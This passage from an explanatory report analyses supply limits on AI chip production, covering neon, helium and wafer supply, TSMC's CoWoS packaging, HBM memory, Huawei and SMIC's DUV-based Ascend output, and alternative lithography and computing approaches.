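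Hydrofluoric acid production could probably scale up in the same time. Crude hydrogen fluoride is plentiful, and several companies in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can purify it.

Neon needs more equipment, but air will not run out. To meet ten times South Korea's 2022 demand, the country would need about 62 units the size of POSCO's, each handling at least 1.2 billion cubic metres of air a year. Recycling would reduce that number, because the lasers don't use the neon up:

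**new gas needed = gas used × (1 − share recovered)**

If fabs recovered three quarters of their neon, about 16 units would be enough. SK Hynix and TEMC have developed a way to capture and purify used neon, according to Asia Economy's *SK Hynix Develops Neon Gas Recycling Technology*. After the 2014 shortage, analysts expected new neon capacity to take years to build, but adding equipment to existing oxygen plants should be faster than building from nothing. With recycling, neon supply could probably keep pace with new fabs.

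Silicon wafers are harder to supply. The trade association SEMI counted about 12.3 billion square inches of silicon shipped in 2024, or about 112 million wafers of the size leading-edge fabs use. Making ten times the 2025 leading-edge output would take 31.5 million extra wafers, or 28 per cent more silicon. AI chips also need memory, and at Patel's ratio of about 2.8 memory wafers for each logic wafer, that would take another 88 million wafers and more than double total demand for silicon.

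Wafer makers would then have to build as much capacity in a few years as they have built over decades. They could build many plants at once, but each would take about two and a half years and need crystal-growing furnaces, polishing machines and crucibles. Wafers might therefore arrive later than the fabs that need them. Demand for pure quartz would rise too, and it is unclear how fast Spruce Pine could expand its output or how quickly synthetic quartz could replace it.

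Helium supply is the least likely to keep up without recycling. If chipmaking uses a fifth of the world's supply, making ten times as many chips would take twice the current world output, before counting hospitals and other users. To make that many chips without buying more helium than they do now, fabs would have to recover 90 per cent of what they use. Helium comes mainly from certain natural gas fields and escapes into space once released, so growth models also have to treat it as exhaustible.

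## Memory and packaging for AI chips, 2023 to 2026

Shortages of chemicals and gases have so far barely limited the supply of AI chips. Between 2023 and 2026 the main limit was first packaging, then power and data centres, and then memory and leading-edge wafers. Patel gives roughly this order and explains it by lead times. Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, while a fab takes two to three years. Once buyers were paying for more of everything, suppliers that could expand quickly caught up, and the bottleneck moved to those that took longer.

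The order of the shortages is clearer than their dates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which tracks components from early 2024, dates the packaging shortage to late 2024 and early 2025, and the start of the memory bottleneck to later in 2025. Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reports that by September 2026 TSMC was short of 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and packaging capacity at the same time.

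### Almost five times the packaging in two years

In CoWoS packaging, TSMC sets the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them. The industry measures CoWoS capacity in wafers of interposers. TSMC doesn't publish the number, so Epoch AI compiled these estimates from trade sources:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Midpoint | Compared with a year earlier |
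|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 14,500 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 37,500 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 70,000 | 1.9 times |

At the midpoints of the ranges, capacity doubled about every 10 or 11 months. The ranges are wide enough that capacity could have grown by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 in 2025.

TSMC's packaging capacity grew quickly partly because it started from a small base. Adding 23,000 wafers a month in 2024 more than doubled it. The same addition would have increased leading-edge wafer production, which was about 280,000 a month in 2025, by only 8 per cent.

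Packaging is also much simpler than making the dies. The wiring on an interposer is coarse enough to print without EUV machines. Packaging tools used to arrive within three to six months, while chipmakers wait more than a year for an EUV machine.

However, new packaging buildings are not especially quick to build. Samsung broke ground on an HBM packaging plant at Onyang, South Korea, on 12 November 2026 and plans to start the line 19 months later, in June 2028, according to *Samsung вложит $34 млрд в производство памяти HBM* (2026). Korean press reports put mass production as late as May 2029, which Samsung has not confirmed. TSMC must therefore have put most of its 2024 growth into buildings that already existed or were well under way.

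Production of leading-edge wafers could not grow that fast because TSMC had no cleanrooms or tools ready. Chiam and colleagues point out that the company's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began. Besides the 3-nanometre fab planned in Tainan for 2028, TSMC has another there due to start production in the first half of 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). The planned doubling of 2-nanometre capacity in 2027 is an exception, but that process is new and started from almost no capacity, and TSMC began building the fabs years ago.

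### Packaging gets tight again

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought the packaging shortage was easing. TSMC was planning its CoWoS capacity around the 3-nanometre wafers it expected to have, since extra packaging capacity is useless without dies to package. By October, TSMC was considering a 20 per cent price increase for CoWoS, and the wait for tools had grown to as long as eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

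Testing had become a limit too. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as the Hopper generation before it, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. If a company doubles its chip output and each chip takes three and a half times as long to test, it needs seven times as many testers.

TSMC still plans to expand quickly. Industry estimates in the same article put its capacity at over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, quotes analysts who expect 130,000 at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028. The 106,000 may be an average for the year. Both forecasts can be right only if growth drops to about 15 per cent in 2028.

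The research firm DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to need an average of about 180,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027, 聯合新聞網 reported in *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. TSMC would average almost exactly that if it grew steadily from 130,000 to 227,000 wafers a month during the year, so there is no slack for delays. Other companies can take some of the overflow. DIGITIMES expects the packaging firms ASE and Amkor to handle 466,000 wafers of similar work in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026, mostly for server processors built from chiplets. Customers have far fewer alternatives to TSMC for leading-edge wafers than for packaging.

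### Why HBM takes so much silicon

HBM consists of ordinary memory dies, called DRAM, stacked on top of each other with connections running vertically through the silicon. The stack gives the processor a very wide path to its data. Patel gives the figures for one stack of HBM4, the type used with Rubin:

2,048 bits × 10 billion transfers a second ÷ 8 bits in a byte ≈ 2.5 trillion bytes a second

Ordinary memory connected along the same length of the processor's edge would deliver 64 to 128 billion bytes a second, 20 to 40 times less than high-bandwidth memory. A processor with ordinary memory could store more data for the same amount of silicon, but it would spend most of its time waiting for that data. AI chip designers therefore can't easily avoid the shortage by switching to ordinary memory.

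Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, rising to nearly four times with HBM4 and further with the version after it. A Micron executive quoted by S&P Global (2026) also puts the ratio above three and says it grows with each generation.

Part of the extra area HBM needs per usable bit goes to the vertical connections and the circuits that drive them. The rest is wasted, because one bad connection can ruin a whole stack. If an HBM die held half as many bits per square centimetre as ordinary DRAM, and two thirds of the dies ended up in working stacks, each usable bit would take three times the area.

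Taller memory stacks waste more chips because one bad layer ruins the whole stack. If each layer has a 97 per cent chance of being good and well connected, 78 per cent of eight-layer stacks work, but only 69 per cent of twelve-layer ones. Several AI chip designers are moving from eight layers to twelve. Customers are also asking for faster connections, which memory makers struggle to produce at an acceptable yield.

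Each processor also has more memory. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the previous generation's H200. The four largest AI chip designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Memory's share of the cost rose from 52 to 63 per cent between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

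### Why the cleanrooms were missing

Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building new fabs. Patel says his firm was predicting a surge in demand in 2024, because AI models that reason at length have to keep more data in memory. Memory prices did not reflect this for about a year, and the makers took another three to six months to start building. Because construction takes two years, he expects few useful new fabs before late 2027 or 2028.

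By this account, three to four years separate the early signs of demand from the first extra output, and construction takes only about half of that. Better forecasts, or customers willing to pay in advance, could have removed much of the rest. Customers are willing now: Epoch AI reports that some have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines. (Memory makers accounted for 51 per cent of ASML's system sales in the first quarter of 2026, as Mujtaba reported in *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*.)

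| Project | Stage | Due |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, first DRAM fab in Yongin, South Korea | 89% complete in November 2026 | First cleanroom in February 2027 |
| Micron, first new DRAM fab in Idaho | Under construction in June 2025 | First wafers in the second half of 2027, on the plan of June 2025 |
| Samsung, HBM packaging in Onyang | Begun in November 2026 | Line starts in June 2028 |
| Micron, more DRAM cleanrooms | Extra spending announced in September 2026 | Late 2028 and after |

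Large amounts of memory will arrive only after these dates. Yongin will still need its tools in February, so it will probably add little memory before late 2027. Customers will have to qualify the memory from Idaho after the first wafers come out, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025).

SK Hynix has brought its schedule for the whole Yongin site forward by 12 years, as Wang (2026) reported in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*. But it moved up the opening of the first cleanroom by only three months, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Inside SK hynix’s $655 million chip test bed*. A company with enough money can start later fabs much sooner, but it can do little to speed up one already under construction. Micron told investors in June that long construction times, permits and a shortage of skilled construction workers were holding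 back new fabs everywhere.

Micron expects the industry's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by a little over 20 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. At 22 per cent a year, shipments would double in about three and a half years. HBM output can grow faster than that only if manufacturers shift wafers from other kinds of memory.

### Taking capacity from phones and computers

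Most of the growth in AI's supply of leading-edge wafers in 2025 probably came from AI taking a larger share of output rather than from growth in total output. Logic dies stayed at 13 to 14 per cent of component costs while those costs rose from $22 billion to $52 billion, so spending on logic dies rose by a factor of about 2.4. At constant wafer prices, the four designers would have used 2.4 times as many wafers as in 2024. If total output grew by 20 per cent, their share would have doubled. The actual rise was probably smaller, because Epoch AI puts the share at about 11 per cent for 2024 and 2025 together and about 12 per cent for 2025 alone.

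Phone and computer makers did not necessarily get fewer wafers in 2025. On these figures, the designers used about 230,000 more wafers than in 2024, or 7 per cent of the 2024 supply. If total output grew by more than 7 per cent, other customers together got at least as many wafers as before. Epoch AI calls logic a "softer constraint" than packaging or memory because AI companies could outbid other customers for it.

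Other users are squeezed much harder in 2026, as AI chips move to the 3-nanometre node. Chiam and colleagues expect AI's share of that node to rise from just under 60 per cent in 2026 to 86 per cent in 2027, which would leave almost nothing for phones and computers. Some phone chips will move to the 2-nanometre node instead.

Patel goes further and says that phones and computers have no more capacity to give up, but his own forecasts contradict this. He expects phone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027, mostly because memory has become so expensive. Making fewer phones would free some memory and logic. Chiam and colleagues, who work at the same firm, expect sales of consumer devices to fall by only 10 to 15 per cent in 2026.

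They also calculate how much DRAM such a fall would release. A 25 per cent cut in consumer shipments would free enough bits to equal almost 80 per cent of the year's HBM demand. That sounds like plenty, but the same wafers hold only a quarter to a third as many bits when a manufacturer uses them for HBM:

| Fall in consumer shipments | DRAM freed, as a share of all demand | Extra HBM if all of it went there |
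|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 8–11% |
| 25% | 7% | 20–27% |
| 50% | 14% | 40–53% |

Even halving phone and computer sales would therefore raise HBM supply by only about half. In practice, much of the freed memory would go to ordinary server memory, which AI data centres also need in growing amounts. Ordinary DRAM has become at least as profitable as HBM, so AI companies would have to pay more to get memory makers to switch to HBM.

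Some of this shift is already visible. In the quarter to early September 2026, Micron's phone and computer division was the company's only division to ship less memory than in the previous quarter. Higher prices still raised the division's revenue by 14 per cent.

HBM supply also moved between AI customers. In late 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled HBM ahead of American export controls, and buyers other than the four large designers took about 38 per cent of supply, by Epoch AI's rough estimate. Once the controls blocked sales to China, the American designers could buy most of that supply without anyone building a new production line.

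Manufacturers can also convert old lines to newer products. Samsung plans to raise output of its latest flash memory at one plant in Xi'an, China, from 10,000 to 50,000 wafers a month within a year, mainly by converting lines that make older flash, according to Global Times' *AI memory crunch has a surprisingly simple fix*. Flash stores files and can't replace HBM. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, which has an interest in promoting factories in China, but the speed is believable because the building already exists.

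### A gain that comes only once

Once AI has all of a component, its supply can grow no faster than the total. The table shows the most that AI could still gain by taking over the rest:

| Component | AI's share | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging, 2025 | 80% to over 90% | 1.1–1.25 times |
| HBM, 2025 | Over 90% | 1.1 times |
| All DRAM wafers, 2026 | About 25%, counting only HBM | 4 times |
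| 3-nanometre wafers, 2026 | Just under 60% | 1.7 times |
| 3-nanometre wafers, 2027 (forecast) | 86% | 1.2 times |

The range for CoWoS reflects two estimates by Epoch AI. The DRAM figure follows from estimates by Chiam and colleagues, which imply that HBM makes up about 9 per cent of all DRAM bits but uses three to four times as much area per bit as other DRAM. Reaching the full factor of four would require manufacturers to stop making memory for phones, computers and ordinary servers, including the servers that AI chips depend on.

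If AGI made computing power valuable enough, AI companies could outbid every other user within months. If 3-nanometre capacity grows by 20 per cent a year, going from 60 per cent of it to all of it would increase their supply by as much as nearly three years of construction, about the time needed to build and ramp up a new fab. They could therefore keep growing fast while they waited for the first fabs ordered after AGI. But if AI already had 86 per cent when AGI arrived, taking the rest would add only as much as about ten months of construction, and growth would slow to the pace of fabs already being built.

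## Huawei and SMIC: older nodes, chiplets and other hardware as substitutes

Once AI chips take up most leading-edge wafers, chipmakers could make more of them in older fabs that don't need EUV machines. China already does this because it has never been able to buy an EUV machine. Huawei designs the Ascend line, the country's most widely used domestic AI processors. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes the newest Ascend dies on a 7-nanometre-class process with DUV machines. Ascend production is the best available test of how much computing power a country can make without EUV, although export controls also limit Huawei in ways that wouldn't affect a company like TSMC.

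### Printing 7-nanometre chips with DUV

The closest spacing a lithography machine can print in one exposure, measured from the centre of one line to the centre of the next, has a physical limit:

**closest spacing = 0.5 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture**

The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. They hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. A single exposure can then print lines no closer than about 71 nanometres apart. Some lines in a 7-nanometre process are only about 40 nanometres apart, so chipmakers use multi-patterning, which builds up one fine layer in several rounds.

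The simplest method divides the pattern between two masks. The machine prints every second line, the fab etches those lines into a hard film, and the machine then prints the lines in between. If the second set lands a few nanometres to one side, some gaps are too narrow and others too wide. Another method avoids this by printing widely spaced lines and coating them with a thin film. Etching clears the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides of each line. When the fab dissolves the original line, two thin walls remain, so the pattern has twice as many lines as the mask. The fab can repeat these steps to get four times as many, but then it needs extra exposures to cut the long walls into useful shapes.

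A 7-nanometre chip can take up to 34 patterning steps with DUV, compared with nine with EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Each exposure also requires more coating, etching, cleaning and measuring. If each of the 25 extra steps ruined 1 per cent of the dies, 78 per cent would survive.

The extra steps also take time. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that SMIC takes about eight months to turn wafers into finished Ascend processors, while TSMC takes about three on similar nodes. Three months looks short even for an older process, so the true gap may be smaller. But if eight months is right, SMIC's engineers can complete only one or two full rounds of experiments a year.

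SMIC has had trouble with yield for years. Fortune (2024) reported that SMIC was struggling to make even 7-nanometre chips at steady volumes. Multi-patterning can't be the whole explanation, because TSMC's first 7-nanometre process also relied on it, using only DUV, and still reached a low defect density within a year of starting volume production. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) attributes SMIC's low yields to an immature process, export controls and the large size of the Ascend dies. Dutch export rules, for example, forbid ASML from improving the alignment of machines it has already sold to China, or from raising their speed by more than 1 per cent.

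### Smaller dies, two to a package

Huawei can reduce the silicon ruined by each defect by using chiplets, which are small dies made separately and joined in one package. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, joins two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950, its main chip for 2026, joins two of about 400.

In an Epoch AI example, a 137-square-millimetre phone chip has a yield of 70 per cent, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre under the yield formula. The table applies this defect density to both Ascend chips, then repeats the calculation with 0.1, which a mature process might reach. The table excludes packaging losses.

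| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies that fit on a wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield of each die at 0.26 defects | 18% | 35% |
| Working two-die chips per wafer | 7 | 25 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 6 | 13 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer at 0.1 defects | 16 | 24 |

The computing power per chip comes from Epoch AI's figures, which put the 950 at about half an H100 and imply about 0.8 of an H100 for the 910C. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the 910C figure uses 16-bit numbers and the 950 figure uses 8-bit ones. At SMIC's likely yields, switching from the 910C to the 950 roughly doubles the computing power from each wafer, even though each chip has lower rated performance.

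### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei doesn't publish its output, and the estimates differ a lot:

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 chips, including 653,000 of the 910C | Under 1 million without more foreign HBM |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | About 300,000 of the 910C | About 600,000 of the 910C (planned) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million (median) |

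The Bloomberg figures come from IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, which puts planned 2026 output at roughly double that of 2025. For the 910C alone, the two estimates for 2025 therefore differ by more than a factor of two. The other two sources agree closely on the 2025 total, but they are not fully independent, because Epoch AI uses data from Patel's firm for parts of its model.

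The comparison with NVIDIA is more certain because the gap is so large. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips will provide 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, against 23 million from NVIDIA. Huawei's total is less than 4 per cent of NVIDIA's, and at most 6 per cent across the range of the estimates.

Much of this computing power didn't come from SMIC. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and it could draw on China's stockpile of about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Huawei's output up to 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what China could make alone.

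Memory is the tighter limit in 2026. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they call these figures conservative. At 60,000 wafers a month and 13 H100-equivalents per wafer, SMIC could make dies for about 9 million H100-equivalents a year, ten times what Epoch AI expects from Huawei. Phones and other AI chips need some of those wafers. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. But even a third of SMIC's capacity would produce more dies than Huawei could supply with memory.

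Huawei has partly worked around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues expected Chinese-made HBM to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, and they considered slower kinds of memory unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei then split the Ascend 950 into two versions, one with HBM and one that probably uses memory similar to that in phones. The second version suits the stage when a model reads a prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. Epoch AI attributes half of Huawei's 2026 chips to this version. Still, Huawei's chairman Eric Xu admitted in October that the company lacked the capacity to meet demand even in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

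Output could grow quickly from this low base. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese memory makers process 2 million wafers a month and use 30 per cent of them for HBM. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, about as much as the world added in 2025. That would be 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, or a doubling roughly every year for four years, without EUV machines. It would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to make in 2028.

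### 384 weak chips against 72 strong ones

Huawei also makes up for weak chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks, using copper cables within each rack and optical links between racks. NVIDIA's NVL72, from the same period, connects 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack.

The table multiplies per-chip figures by the number of chips. It treats a Blackwell chip as equal to 2.5 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The electricity figures use rough assumptions of 1.5 kilowatts per Huawei chip and 2 kilowatts per NVIDIA chip, including a share of the networking and other equipment.

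| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, 16-bit (H100-equivalents) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes a second) | 1,230 | 580 | 2.1 |
| Electricity (kilowatts) | 580 | 140 | 4 |
| Area of compute dies (square centimetres) | 5,100 | 1,150 | 4.4 |

The Huawei system has more computing power on paper, but it uses about 2.4 times as much electricity for the same amount of computing. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doubles Blackwell's speed, but the 910C has no native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so the NVL72 is about 20 per cent faster in that format.

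CloudMatrix's extra electricity use may be acceptable where power is plentiful. Its extra silicon use is a more serious problem when fabs are scarce, because linking chips into a larger machine doesn't increase the supply of chips, and CloudMatrix needs about 2.6 times as much working silicon for each unit of computing power.

Larger systems also lose some of their computing power to communication between chips. Every chip in an NVL72 can exchange data with the other 71 at full speed. CloudMatrix chips can also all communicate at their full speed, which is a little under half that of the NVL72's chips. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will link 8,192 chips, but it can't give all of them full-speed connections at once. Data travelling between distant chips will share links that can become congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much this slows the system.

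Software widens the gap further. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers helping on site, and went back to NVIDIA. DeepSeek has since released tools that make Ascend easier to use, according to ServerNews, so the software gap is probably narrowing.

### A threefold gap or a twentyfold one?

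In Patel's interview, the interviewer argues that the world's old fabs could add a lot of computing power if a 7-nanometre wafer is only two or three times worse than a new one. NVIDIA's A100, which TSMC made on its 7-nanometre process, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. He gives the newer B100 a little over 1,000 trillion, about three times as many. Part of that gain came from better design, which engineers could repeat on the old process.

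A full-speed Blackwell chip does about eight times as many 16-bit operations per second as an A100, but it has two large dies and the A100 has one. The gain for the same area of silicon is therefore about fourfold, so a factor of three is slightly low.

Patel replies that counting operations misses most of the difference. Companies spread a large model over many chips, and data moves more slowly between chips than within one. By his figures, it moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second within a chip, about 1 terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and about 0.1 between racks. The same model needs more chips if they are weaker, so more of its data has to move over the slower connections. Patel says that when Blackwell and the earlier Hopper generation each run large Chinese models at 100 tokens (pieces of words) a second, Blackwell performs about 20 times better, whereas counting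 operations alone would give a difference of two or three times.

However, as Patel points out, TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell on closely related processes, so smaller transistors can't explain the twentyfold gap. If more arithmetic accounts for a factor of 2.5, the remaining factor of eight comes from faster links, more memory bandwidth and joining 72 chips instead of a few. Most of these improvements don't need a new node, and Huawei's CloudMatrix already uses some of them with 7-nanometre-class chips.

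Patel's twentyfold gap also depends on the test. At 100 tokens a second for each user, slow links hurt Hopper badly, and the gap would be smaller for work that can wait. Software can also change such ratios without any change in the hardware. Epoch AI cites measurements in which the same NVIDIA rack produced nearly five times as many tokens after a change of software package. This probably explains little of Patel's gap, since he says that both generations ran highly optimised software.

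Some of NVIDIA's advantage comes from the process node. Epoch AI puts TSMC's current 3-nanometre process at 224 million transistors per square millimetre and SMIC's best at 113 million. It expects NVIDIA's lead over Huawei's Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, as Rubin replaces Blackwell. Rubin has about twice the Ascend's compute die area and twice its transistor density, which together account for a factor of four. Higher clock speeds, a larger power budget and circuits designed for 4-bit arithmetic account for a further factor of about 4.4. A 7-nanometre chip could copy the circuits, but its larger transistors use more energy per operation, so it would reach cooling limits sooner.

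Patel adds that engineers can do anything with packaging at 3 nanometres that they can do at 7. This is a good reason to doubt that Huawei will catch up with NVIDIA, but a weaker objection to using old fabs alongside new ones, since wafers from an old fab add to total computing capacity even if they are always several times worse.

### What converting old fabs would add

The interviewer guesses that the world can make about 150,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres. This is not a measured figure, and some of those lines may already have moved to other products. Suppose AI took half of them, that yields matched a mature TSMC process, and that each wafer gave 24 H100-equivalents, as with the Ascend 950 at 0.1 defects per square centimetre:

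150,000 × 12 × 0.5 × 24 ≈ 22 million H100-equivalents a year

That is more than the 13 million the world added in 2025 and about as much as NVIDIA will ship in 2026. It could also arrive quickly, because the buildings, tools and process already exist. Designers would need to prepare a chip for the old process, though AGI could probably speed up that work. The first wafers would then take about five months to become processors.

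Memory makes this much harder. Matching the computing power of 22 million H100s would take about 43 million chips of the Ascend 950's design. At 96 to 144 gigabytes each, they would need 2.4 to 3.6 times as much HBM as all the chips NVIDIA will ship in 2026, if each of those carries 288 gigabytes. Epoch AI finds that NVIDIA's 2026 chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's. While HBM is scarce, each stack would therefore support more computing power on a new chip than on an old one.

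Huawei's way round the HBM shortage would help here too. If the 43 million chips each had 128 gigabytes of ordinary memory, they would take about 15 per cent of the world's DRAM, roughly what halving phone and computer sales would free. These chips would be well suited to processing prompts but poorly suited to generating long answers. Chips from the old fabs could therefore handle the prompts, leaving the newer chips, with their HBM, for the rest of the work.

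The interviewer also suggests that old fabs might supply another 50 or 100 gigawatts of chips. Measuring chip supply in gigawatts overstates the contribution of old chips, because a less efficient chip does less computing with the same power. On the assumptions in the table above, a gigawatt of CloudMatrix systems does about 40 per cent as much 16-bit computing as a gigawatt of NVL72 racks.

Conversion works only once, as does taking wafers from phones. After that, making more 7-nanometre chips requires new fabs, which use DUV machines instead of EUV but take about as long to build as leading-edge ones. If an immersion machine runs at half the 295 wafers an hour that Tom's Hardware gives for ASML's NXT:2100i, and is available for 90 per cent of the year, it can make almost 1.2 million passes a year. A fab that makes 100,000 wafers a month with 34 passes each would then need about 35 machines,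 not counting those for coarser layers. ASML ships about 130 immersion machines a year, but leading-edge and memory fabs need them too. New DUV fabs could ease a shortage of EUV machines, but they would still have to wait for construction, lithography tools and memory.

### China's own lithography machines

China has bought most of its DUV machines from ASML, including an estimated 70 per cent of the immersion systems ASML sold in 2024. China is now starting to make its own. Potkin reported in July 2026 that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna was leading the work (*Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*). Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* gives targets of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The first are to go to SMIC, the chipmaker Hua Hong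 and the memory maker CXMT.

The 20 machines planned for 2027 probably won't work as well as ASML's. A summary carried by Euronext said that they lagged on performance and reliability and needed more testing before fabs could use them in mass production. If they did match ASML's, they could support about 58,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres. Tom's Hardware reported that SMIC was already testing a related Chinese machine designed for 28-nanometre chips, though multi-patterning could take it to 7 or even 5. Patel thinks China might make around 100 DUV machines a year by 2030, but calls this a shot in the dark.

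EUV is much further away. According to StratNews Global, a secret project in Shenzhen has built a prototype partly from components of older ASML machines, and the government wants it to produce working chips by 2028. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

Two Chinese start-ups showed progress on EUV light sources in late 2026. Langdao Silex says its prototype produces more than 15 watts and has 90 per cent domestic components, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Nobody has independently verified the power figure. ASML's sources produce about 500 watts, and a machine with 3 per cent of that light would print only around ten wafers an hour. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in November that EUVIC Optics has a prototype that its founder says is already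 good enough for inspecting chips and developing photoresist. Both uses need far less power than a production machine does.

Langdao Silex promises a commercial product within three to five years. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Patel expects China to have working machines by 2030, but not many. He notes that ASML had EUV working in some form in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to get it into mass production. China has the advantage of knowing that the design works, but it has to rebuild the supply of mirrors, stages and light sources that ASML gets from specialists.

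### Other ways to print and compute

Stacking logic dies is the most advanced of Huawei's remaining options. Huawei's method, LogicFolding, splits a circuit between two layers of silicon and joins them with dense copper connections. Huawei says its first phone chip made this way is in mass production and has 53.5 per cent more transistors in the same footprint (Global Times, *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*). The first Ascend chip to use LogicFolding is due in 2030.

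Stacking saves space and shortens the wires, but a fab still has to make the silicon for the second layer, so stacking does little to raise computing power per wafer. It can also reduce yield. If 70 per cent of small dies work and the fab bonds them without testing them first, about half the two-layer stacks will work. At the same defect density, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies work, so about 1 per cent of their stacks would. Testing dies before bonding would avoid much of this loss.

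Wafer-scale chips are also already on sale. The American company Cerebras makes one processor from a whole wafer, so data can cross it without leaving the silicon. The processor needs no HBM, but it holds only 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer, and storing a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would take 23 wafers. TSMC makes it on a 5-nanometre process, so it competes with other AI chips for advanced wafers. Tesla's Dojo, which put 25 chips on a wafer-sized package, also used no HBM. Patel says Dojo was excellent for older image-recognition models but badly suited to language models.

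Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned template into the resist, like a stamp. Canon delivered its first commercial machine to a Texas research institute in September 2024. The machine costs $15–20 million, about a tenth as much as a low-NA EUV machine, and can print lines 14 nanometres wide at 80 to 100 wafers an hour. Judging by its specifications, its main weakness is alignment. Its layers can be off by 2.4 to 3.2 nanometres, and a leading-edge chip allows only three. The template also touches the wafer, so a trapped particle can ruin a die. No major contract chipmaker has committed to using it for logic in volume. Memory is a more likely use, because its repetitive patterns tolerate defects better.

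X-ray lithography is at an earlier stage. In October 2025 the American start-up Substrate showed patterns about 12 nanometres wide, which it said it had printed with X-rays from a particle accelerator. If its path to production were as long as ASML's was for EUV, volume chip production would begin in the early 2030s.

Photonic processors do arithmetic with light and could in principle do without the smallest transistors. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter published results for one that ran standard image and language models at about 65 trillion 16-bit operations a second. It is about a fifteenth as fast as an H100 and still relies on ordinary chips for control and memory. Analogue computers, which represent numbers as continuous quantities such as voltage or brightness, are further behind. The same year, Microsoft researchers described one that combined light and electronics and ran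 models with a few thousand parameters, while leading language models have hundreds of billions or more.

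## Two forecasts that lead times will hold growth down

Old fabs and other substitutes can raise the supply of computing power once, but continued growth needs new fabs and new machines. Two forecasts try to estimate how much waiting for these will slow growth. John Coleman, an engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States, expects AGI to speed up chip production only slightly. Two writers at Epoch AI expect AI companies' computing power to grow more slowly as they expand, because larger projects take longer to build.

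### An engineer's estimate

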